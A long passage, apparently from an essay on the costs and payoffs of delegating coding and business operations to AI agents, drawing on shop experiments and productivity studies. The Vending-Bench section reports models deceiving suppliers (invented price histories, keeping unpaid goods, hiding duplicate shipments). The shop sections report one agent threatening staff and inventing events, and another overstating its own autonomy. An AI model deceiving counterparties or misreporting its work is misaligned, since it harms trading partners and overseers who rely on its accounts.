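Lastly, a person must be able to take over, because sooner or later there will be a fault the agent can't repair, perhaps one that stops customers from paying. If nobody on the team knows the code, whoever takes over will have to learn it before fixing the fault. How much this matters depends on how much harm the delay does. If the fault is in a page of opening hours, the team can wait or have an agent write a new page.

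These conditions are easiest to meet for a small module with a clear boundary and thorough tests. They are much harder for a system full of unwritten rules, and harder still if an agent will be responsible for the system for weeks rather than making changes on request.

### Questions before keeping the code

The programmer can estimate M well enough by asking a few questions before she accepts a change. The answers differ sharply between the gift vouchers, which the shop will keep for years, and the script that renames copies of 200 product photos:

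| Question | Gift vouchers | Photo script |
|---|---|---|
| How often will someone change it? | About ten times a year, so 18 extra minutes each time cancel the saving | Never |
| Who will make the next change? | A named colleague, who has read the code and can explain it | Nobody, since an agent can write another script |
| Does it repeat existing code? | She looks for a second date or price calculation and has the agent reuse the first | It doesn't matter |
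| What could she delete? | Settings, checks and comments that no requirement needs | Nothing is worth the time |
| What will catch a mistake next year? | A test for each rule, with expected results from the accountant | She looks through the renamed copies today |
| Where are the reasons? | In the issue, with a short note beside any odd rule in the code | She doesn't need any |

For the vouchers, answering these questions might take an hour and a half, including the conversation with the colleague. That reduces the time saved from 12 hours to 10.5. If the answers prevent even three minutes of extra work on each of the 40 later changes, they save two hours, which is more than they took. Asking the same questions about the photo script would take longer than writing the script.

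If no colleague can take the code on, she could write the expiry and refund rules by hand and delegate only the page where customers choose a voucher. If she expects several more requests for the same feature, she should test each change fully before starting the next, because unnoticed faults did a lot of damage to later work in the benchmarks.

A low M doesn't make a task safe. Deleting idle accounts needs no upkeep, but it still belongs in the strictest approval grade.

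Throwaway tools also often stay in use. If the photo script works well, a colleague may ask for a copy, and by spring the shop may be running it on every delivery of new products. The programmer can delete the script after use, or add an expiry date in its first line so that it stops working after that. If someone asks for it again, she should go through the questions properly. By then she will know what the script is for, so having an agent write a clean version from a specification may take less time than tidying the old one.

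## Giving an AI agent continuing responsibility

Every task so far has ended with a result that the programmer can accept or reject. Suppose the shop puts an agent in charge of its invoices, with permission to change the invoice code whenever it sees a need. This job has no end, so V, the time the programmer spends checking, keeps growing. If she checks the agent's work for ten minutes each working day, that comes to about 40 hours a year. If keeping the invoices correct by hand would take her only 30 hours a year, she loses time even if the agent never makes a mistake.

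Even an agent with a long time horizon also needs abilities that a single task hardly tests. It has to notice when a tax rate changes, even if nobody opens an issue. It has to remember that it promised a customer a corrected invoice a month earlier. It has to decide whether to tidy code now when doing so won't save time until next year. And it has to find and repair its own mistakes without a reviewer pointing them out. Even benchmarks in which agents repeatedly extend their own code test little of this, because the benchmark supplies every new requirement.

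The best-documented experiments with this kind of responsibility involve shops rather than software.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The first phase lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai of Futurism. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack. For physical work it emailed Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, which Claudius did not know. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

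The shop lost money. The steepest loss came after one employee's light-hearted request started a craze for metal cubes, and Claudius bought many of them and priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

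Claudius also repeated a mistake after acknowledging it. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius's strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when it invented a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. After a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Claudius recovered after it noticed the date was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting in which security staff explained that it had all been a joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

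### Procedures, a manager and more machines

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business added a second machine in San Francisco, expanded to offices in New York and London, and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser, reminders and an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect customers' money before ordering, but it could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

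Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to go easy on customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash's management.

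People still had to step in. One employee proposed a contract to lock in a January price for onions, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Anthropic also lent the shopkeeper to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock.

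### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. One agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and opened a shop in San Francisco on 10 April. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and the instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff, although Andon Labs formally employs them. After five months the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

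Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

Luna, Andon Market's AI agent, wrote a post called *On Running a Real Business* in which it claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. But one of the store's clerks told IEEE Spectrum that he more or less ran the store himself, and described Luna as "an AI that has a checklist". He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

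Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April with a starting budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, and sold $5,700 of food and drink. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it forgot to order bread, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

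Andon Labs suspects the cause is the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

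The losses alone are weak evidence about either agent, because nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget, and many new shops lose money in their first months. The forgotten policy and the repeated ordering are better evidence, because a competent manager would have avoided both with little effort.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest experiment with real money began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses they had devised, with $1,000 for each. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and the rules allowed no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money.

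GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2 took in $698 but lost an average of $203 per business, according to an AI-written summary in SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026). The results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists five businesses with an average loss of $203 and 11 sales between them. The largest loss was $503, by a business that sold funeral programmes.

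An agent that did nothing would have finished first, because it would have lost no money. Owners recover little of what they spend on a website or advertising within three days, so the experiment could not reward an agent for spending money now to earn more later. It does show that none of these models could find a quick profit without help.

### A simulated year

Simulations can run for longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers and bargains with them by email, and some of them cheat or go out of business. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, far more than fit into the agent's context window, so it has to rely on notes and reminders. These were the average final balances in September 2026, over five or six runs per model:

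| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

All of these models multiplied their money many times over, but Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000.

An AI agent can reach a high balance while managing a business badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real business that did this would risk losing its suppliers or ending up in court.

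A low balance in a simulated business can also mislead. Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November at running a simulated vending machine, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised the simulation and recalled details of the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. It might take more risks in a business it did not recognise as a simulation.

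### A hundred decisions in a row

Small error rates, which compounded over 20 requests in the coding benchmarks, matter more in a job with no end. If an agent's decisions are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that n in a row are right is pⁿ. At 99% reliability, that chance is 37% for 100 decisions and 0.004% for 1,000. An agent that makes 30 decisions a day reaches its hundredth on the fourth day. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% only postpones the problem, because the chance still falls to 37% by 1,000 decisions.

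Compounding a small error rate over many decisions correctly gives the chance of a flawless run, but most businesses don't need a flawless run. If each of the 3,000 messages in a short Vending-Bench run were a decision with a 1% chance of error, the chance of a flawless run would be less than one in a trillion. The agents still finish the year with a profit because they can carry on after a mistake.

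How quickly an agent repairs its mistakes matters more. Suppose each decision has a 1% chance of putting the shop's invoices into a bad state, and each later decision has a 10% chance of fixing them. After 100 decisions, the probability that the invoices are in order is 91%. If the chance of repair is only 1%, the probability is 57%, and with no repairs it is 37%. In the long run, the share of time the invoices are in order is r / (r + e), where r is the chance of repair and e is the chance of error. Doubling r therefore raises this share exactly as much as halving e.

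The simple calculation is too optimistic because one error can cause others. Suppose the agent's first mistake is to write a wrong tax rate in its notes, and that note then gives each later decision a one-in-five chance of going wrong. The chance of 100 flawless decisions is still 37%, but the average number of wrong decisions rises from one to about eight.

The shops had both kinds of trouble. Claudius invented a conversation and then a false biography based on it. Mona tried to fix the problem of fresh tomatoes going off by ordering 22.5 kg of tinned ones for its sandwiches, which was itself a mistake.

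### Better models and better records

It is unclear how much newer models contributed to Project Vend's recovery, because the tools, instructions and procedures changed during the same months. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. To separate the causes, someone would have to test the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

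Vending-Bench comes closer to isolating the effect of the model, because every model runs the same business. GPT-6 Astra finished with 61% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol, so better models help. But newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, although with so few runs that could be chance.

Better models did not stop Luna from forgetting its policy or Mona from forgetting its orders. Both failures look easier to fix with records. Luna still had the policy in its memory and acted on it once somebody told it to look. A rule to reread the policy after every third late arrival would have had the same effect months earlier. A list of recent orders could have appeared whenever Mona placed a new one, much as Claudius's inventory list came to show what each item had cost.

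Supervision helped when the supervisor had information the agent lacked, such as the law on onions. An AI supervisor may do better than Seymour Cash if it runs on a different model or has different information.

### From shops to software

Software is in some ways a more favourable setting for an agent than a shop, which can fail because nobody wants its products, however well the agent runs it. An agent that maintains invoicing code can run tests after every change, consult a complete history of earlier versions and undo a mistake in seconds. It also doesn't need people to do physical work for it. So an agent that cannot run a café might still be able to maintain a small, well-tested module.

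Software is harder in other ways. Most of the agents' mistakes in the shops were small and easy to see, like Mona's odd purchases, which the baristas in Stockholm put on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. A security flaw is much harder to notice. None of the shops required an agent to keep changing a complicated structure whose parts depend on one another, and both of the 2026 shops had been open for less than eight months by early December. A codebase may need maintenance for decades, and some of its worst problems take years to appear, so these experiments can't show how an agent would cope with them.

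The programmer could also keep overall responsibility and give the agent only the parts she can foresee, as scheduled tasks. On the first working day of each month, the agent could compare the shop's tax rates with the official ones, produce a set of test invoices and go through a written list of promises to customers. It would then report its findings and propose changes, which she would spend half an hour reviewing. That is six hours a year, compared with 30 for doing the work by hand or 40 for daily supervision. She would still have to notice any problems that nobody thought to put on the schedule.

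## From finished tasks to released software

An agent can save a programmer an hour on every task without getting any software to customers sooner. A colleague still has to review each change and someone has to release it, and the agent hasn't made either step faster. The formula for net benefit covers one task at a time, so it can't show whether a whole team finishes more. To find that out, researchers have to follow the work through review and release.

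### More finished changes

Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company each gave an autocomplete tool to a randomly chosen group of their developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those with the tool completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

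The figure was similar for agents at Microsoft, where tens of thousands of engineers could use Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Programmers run both by typing commands in a text window. Engineers who adopted them merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. This estimate is less reliable than one from a trial because the engineers chose whether to use the agents.

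Comparing developers who have an AI tool with colleagues who don't can overstate what their company gains. Suppose reviewers can get through 100 changes a week, and half of the developers get the tool. That half now submits 63 changes a week, and the other half still submits 50. If the reviewers pick changes at random, they approve about 56 from the first group and 44 from the second. The developers with AI finish about 26% more than their colleagues, but the company still finishes 100 changes a week. Nothing suggests that reviewers were this short of time in the trials, but a comparison between colleagues would show the same 26% gap whether they were or not.

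### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed the work as far as the releases that users can install. Using the matched comparison described earlier, they took their main figures from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. Each figure is the average change relative to the developer's own earlier output:

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents |
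|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards the user. The main exception is that unattended agents increase pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

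Adding up each row gives the study's main figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. But no single group of developers went from no AI to all three tools. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures from people who started in 2025. The total for releases also leaves out unattended agents, so the fair comparison for that 30% is the rise of about 140% in commits from the other two tools.

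A company with full-time programmers should expect smaller gains in commits. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their gains are 100% and 10%. The average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. The least active developers gained the most, and among the most active quarter, the gains from the three tools add up to about 90% more commits.

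Part of the gain may also come from people adopting tools just as a busy period begins. The same analysis found 23% more commits for Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Demirer and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the error from this timing, since Docker may itself increase commits.

The release figure is the least reliable. It covers only the minority of developers who had already published releases. Supervised use of Claude Code was associated with 29% more releases, while the effects for GitHub's agent and Codex were close to zero.

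Software releases can rise without use rising. In Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps drew no more ratings in total over their first three months than earlier groups had. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Google's stores for Android apps and browser extensions also gained new products without gaining use. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have only so much attention for new apps. Some apps may also need more than three months to find an audience.

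### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through a series of stages. At each stage, people combine what the previous stage produced with work of their own, such as reviewing changes or deciding what belongs in a release. If AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by A and people do the same amount of work as before, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

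Y = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

w is the weight of the earlier stage's output, between 0 and 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one ingredient makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near zero, the two are like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. When σ is above 1, enough code can make up for any shortage of human work.

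Suppose AI multiplies code by 2.8, the two ingredients have equal weight, and σ is 0.25. Then ρ is −3, and 2.8^(−3) is about 0.046. The average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523, and 0.523^(−1/3) is 1.24, so final output rises by 24%. If code became unlimited, the first term would fall to zero and Y would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. That is a rise of 26%, so the team already has most of the gain that more code can bring.

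At that point, 10% more human work would raise the team's output by about 9.5%, while 10% more code would raise it by only about 0.4%.

The equal weights are only an illustration. When Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to their autocomplete results, they got a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. With these values, the model predicts that 228% more lines lead to 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even unlimited lines would raise the prediction only to about 9.5%.

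The fit is suggestive at best, since it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results and assumes that every step works the same way. The model also holds human work fixed at the later stages, but a programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing, which loosens the limit.

Agents also ease the limit on output. Supervised agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Unattended agents clearly exceeded the prediction only for pull requests. This suggests that agents also help with some of the later work, so the limit will keep moving as they take on more stages, though review and release still depend largely on people for now.

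### Firms with more code and no more finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied whole firms, which avoids comparing colleagues who share reviewers. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and some 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and calendar entries, up to March 2026. Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

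Firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after adopting agents. These figures are averages across everyone at the firm, including people who never used the agent, which is probably why they are lower than the figures for individual developers.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. A firm resolves an issue once the code is in use. They also counted completed epics, groups of issues that make up a whole feature or project. Neither count rose significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks might have grown larger even though their number hadn't, so they trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

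A firm could also benefit by finishing the same work with fewer people, but Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment. They can rule out a drop in total staff of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, so a drop of up to 13.8% remains possible.

In the records, review appears to be the obstacle. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, adds that revisions requested per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. It also describes a junior engineer whose project had only one approver, a senior colleague who looked at the work about once a week.

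Each change returned for revision adds another review to the queue. Suppose a team can do 50 reviews a week. It receives 30 pull requests, and a fifth of them need a second review, which makes 36 reviews. With 23% more pull requests, it would have about 44 reviews and could still keep up. But if two-fifths of those pull requests needed a second review, it would have about 52, and the queue would grow by about two every week until reviewers started skimming.

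If poor drafts are the main cause, the better remedy is for authors to improve them, since hiring more reviewers won't address that cause. But the pattern could have other causes. Pipeline Mag notes that firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would lengthen reviews even if the drafts had not gotten worse.

Chen and Stratton have since extended their data to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) takes the November version as further evidence that teams now produce code faster than developers can read it.

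### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Several of the same researchers had earlier studied the projects that adopted Cursor.

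The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more.

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimate that by April 2026 AI had multiplied the typical adopter's pull requests by 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. It probably also overstates what most companies would see, because the company in the study put no limit on spending. Its average bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

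The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though an order like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain also varied with the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though chance could explain the 12% rise. This is direct evidence that AI helps more in new code, but the newer repositories also used more modern languages and tools, which may be the reason instead.

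Code review changed most. The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

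Because there were so many more pull requests, the number without human review rose faster than the percentage. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, nine times as many.

This did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But neither measure would reveal a security flaw that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change next year.

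AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. They received more comments but needed no more rounds of revision, so the delay may come from reading the code. People were not reviewing code any faster, so the company kept up by having them review less of it.

### Why the findings on final output differ

Demirer and colleagues find that supervised agents raise pull requests by 65% but releases by 20%, less than a third as much. Chen and Stratton find a 23% rise in pull requests and no significant rise in finished work. These results are closer than they look, because the same ratio in Chen and Stratton's firms would mean about 7% more finished work, which their data can't distinguish from zero.

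Different working conditions may explain some of the remaining gap. Someone with a small public project can publish a release whenever she likes, often without asking anybody, while an engineer at a firm usually needs approval from one or more colleagues. The gain from AI should therefore shrink more in firms, even if the tool works equally well in both settings.

Both measures of output are also incomplete. A release counts once whether it contains a year's work or a corrected spelling mistake, and the public data leave out software that companies keep private. Jira issues cover private work, but only if somebody recorded it. If an engineer has an agent fix a small annoyance without opening an issue, the firm is slightly better off but the count doesn't change. He et al. didn't measure final output, so the doubling they found is compatible with either result.

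The choice of tasks may also matter. Jellyfish suggests that many firms use AI cautiously, on maintenance and old bugs instead of the features customers are waiting for. If so, the common rule of giving AI low-stakes work would help explain why firms have so little to show for the extra code. It can't be the whole explanation, because minor bugs also count as issues, so fixing them would have raised the number of resolved issues even if the number of completed features hadn't risen.

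Steps other than review can also delay software after the code is written. O'Reilly cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically. In that data, developers were very active on their own branches, but the flow of changes into the main version was flat or falling. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, and named verification, review and security as the new bottlenecks. If a team speeds up only review, changes might end up waiting at the next stage instead.

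### Whether AI review shortens the queue

When people can't read code fast enough, an AI reviewer is an obvious remedy, and many teams already use one. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code that the agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as changes written by people. The survey also found that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck, but this figure deserves some caution because a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

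An AI reviewer can save people time by finding problems for the author to fix before a colleague opens the change, which reduces the colleague's work and keeps the human check. It can also replace the colleague, but this shortens the review queue only if the team accepts the AI's judgement. In tests by Cuadron and Gupta, AI reviewers either approved most wrong code or rejected a large share of correct code.

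Software companies report good results from their own teams. Atlassian evaluated its AI reviewer for a year across more than 1,900 repositories and says it sped up development cycles by 30.8% and cut comments from human reviewers by 35.6%. But fewer comments can mean that the code is cleaner or that reviewers are reading less of it. At the company that ordered a doubling, reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, because they had less time for each.

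Jellyfish reports that after its own team turned on an AI reviewer, the same developers opened more than twice as many pull requests as before, and reviewers requested 39% fewer changes. But each pull request took longer to complete, which the company attributes to more pull requests competing for the same human reviewers. Developers who used the tool also opened pull requests that were 82% smaller than those of developers who didn't, so the amount of work may not have doubled.

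The largest survey on the question suggests that AI review makes individual reviews easier without clearing the backlog. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), another AI-written summary, describes 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who didn't. This comparison may hide a benefit, since people who are already behind have the most reason to try AI. Respondents rated the things authors do before a colleague sees the change as the most helpful.

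### Choosing tasks when reviewers are busy

Work that is quick to produce can take other people a long time to review. Stephen Toub spent a few hours on a flight giving instructions to an AI, which created five to nine hours of review for the .NET team. If the programmer counts only her own checking in V, she will hand over too many tasks of this kind, so she should include her colleagues' hours too.

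If an agent does a task she would otherwise have done by hand, a colleague would have reviewed the change anyway, so she needs to count only the extra review time that AI-written code takes. If nobody would have done the task without AI, she needs to count all of the review time. The dashboard in the earlier example was worth three hours to the team and took an hour of her time, for a gain of two hours. If a colleague needs an hour and a half to review it, the gain falls to half an hour.

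Even that overstates the gain when reviewers have no time to spare, because reviewing the dashboard then delays other work. Suppose the gift vouchers are worth 40 hours to the shop and take four hours to review, which is 10 hours of value per hour of review. Before review, the dashboard is worth two hours more than it took to make, and a colleague needs 1.5 hours to review it, so it yields about 1.3 hours of value per hour of review. A team with a full review queue should review the vouchers first, even though an agent could write the dashboard in a morning.

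For the same reason, tasks with a strong automatic check are better candidates for handing over. For the German invoice dates, the reviewer can rely on the comparison of old and new output and spend only a few minutes on the code. If a change of the same length is meant to speed up the program but comes with no measurement, the reviewer has to find out whether the program is faster. Tasks with a high p, the chance that the result needs no repair, are also better candidates, because a colleague has to read a faulty draft twice.

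The programmer can do some of the reviewer's work herself. She can read the agent's change before sending it on, delete what nobody asked for and write two sentences about the part she is least sure of. This might take her fifteen minutes, but it saves the team time if it spares two reviewers ten minutes each, and more if it avoids a second round of review.

Teams can also decide in advance which changes need a colleague's review. At the company He and colleagues studied, code received less human review as its volume grew. A graded approval rule like the one described earlier would reserve colleagues' time for the changes that could do the most harm. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how closely, alongside any target for output.

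Limiting unfinished work also helps. If two of her pull requests are already waiting, she could review a colleague's change instead of starting another agent. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, moving an hour from producing code to reviewing it is worth far more once code is plentiful.

She can also use AI for the later stages. Demirer, quoted by MIT Sloan, advises looking for where people spend too much of their time and seeing whether AI can help there. For the shop, that might mean having an agent prepare the comparison of old and new invoices, reproduce a customer's complaint or draft the list of changes for the next release. Each of these could get the corrected invoice to the German customers sooner, even though none adds code to the product.

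A programmer who works alone doesn't have to wait for colleagues, so she keeps more of the time she saves on each task. She still has to test and release everything herself, so if an agent gives her five changes a day and she can properly check only three, she is limited to three.

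## Measuring whether the help paid off

After a few months of handing work to agents, the programmer and her colleagues will have strong opinions about which tasks were worth handing over. Those opinions are hard to check because nobody does the same task both with AI and without it, so the team has to estimate how each task would have gone the other way.

### Why impressions mislead

Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. People still struggle to judge how much AI helps them now that the tools are better. METR's 2026 survey asked in several ways how much value AI adds, and the answers to two of the questions should have matched but didn't. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating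 their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Some survey questions can't distinguish between no change in productivity and a slowdown. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, point out that a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean either. In their systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Many of the results come from the same papers, so the exact gap is uncertain.

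The review also shows why a team can't just look up the answer. Its 45 papers use 187 different markers (anything a researcher treats as a sign of productivity), but a typical paper uses only about five. Even "task completion time" can mean minutes on a clock, a percentage somebody estimated, or a rating on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so two papers that seem to contradict each other may have measured different things. Of the 27 papers that examine productivity directly, 15 discuss other factors that could have affected their results. Wittig and colleagues found 44 such factors in those 15 papers, but 21 came from METR's early-2025 trial alone, and most appear in only one paper.

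### Lines, pull requests and busy weeks

Counts avoid the problem of wishful memories, but a count of lines of code rises when the code is wordier. Kwa looked at ten developers from METR's early-2025 trial who had done tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines (95% interval) on the randomly chosen tasks where they could use AI. Using 1.83 as a rough central figure, he reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to about 4.4 times. He doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise, because most of it came after AI was already writing the majority of the company's code.

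Pull requests are a little better, but anyone can split one into three.

A less obvious problem is that coding hours vary from week to week. Suppose the programmer codes for 30 hours in the week before a release and for 10 hours in a week full of meetings. She will use AI more and finish more pull requests in the busy week, even if AI makes no difference to her speed. A chart of her AI use against her output would show the two rising together.

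### Comparing engineers with themselves

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) addresses this problem with records of 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs all three researchers. They compare each engineer's weeks with her other weeks, so differences in skill, role or team that don't change over time can't affect the result. They also hold constant the hours she spent in code editors and web browsers, and allow for events such as holidays that affect everyone in the same week.

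Adjusting for hours matters because, in the study's model, ten extra hours of coding are associated with about 23% more pull requests, whether or not the engineer uses Copilot.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Pull requests compared with the same engineer's weeks without Copilot |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | 21% more |
| 42–164 | 39% more |
| 165 or more | 41% more |

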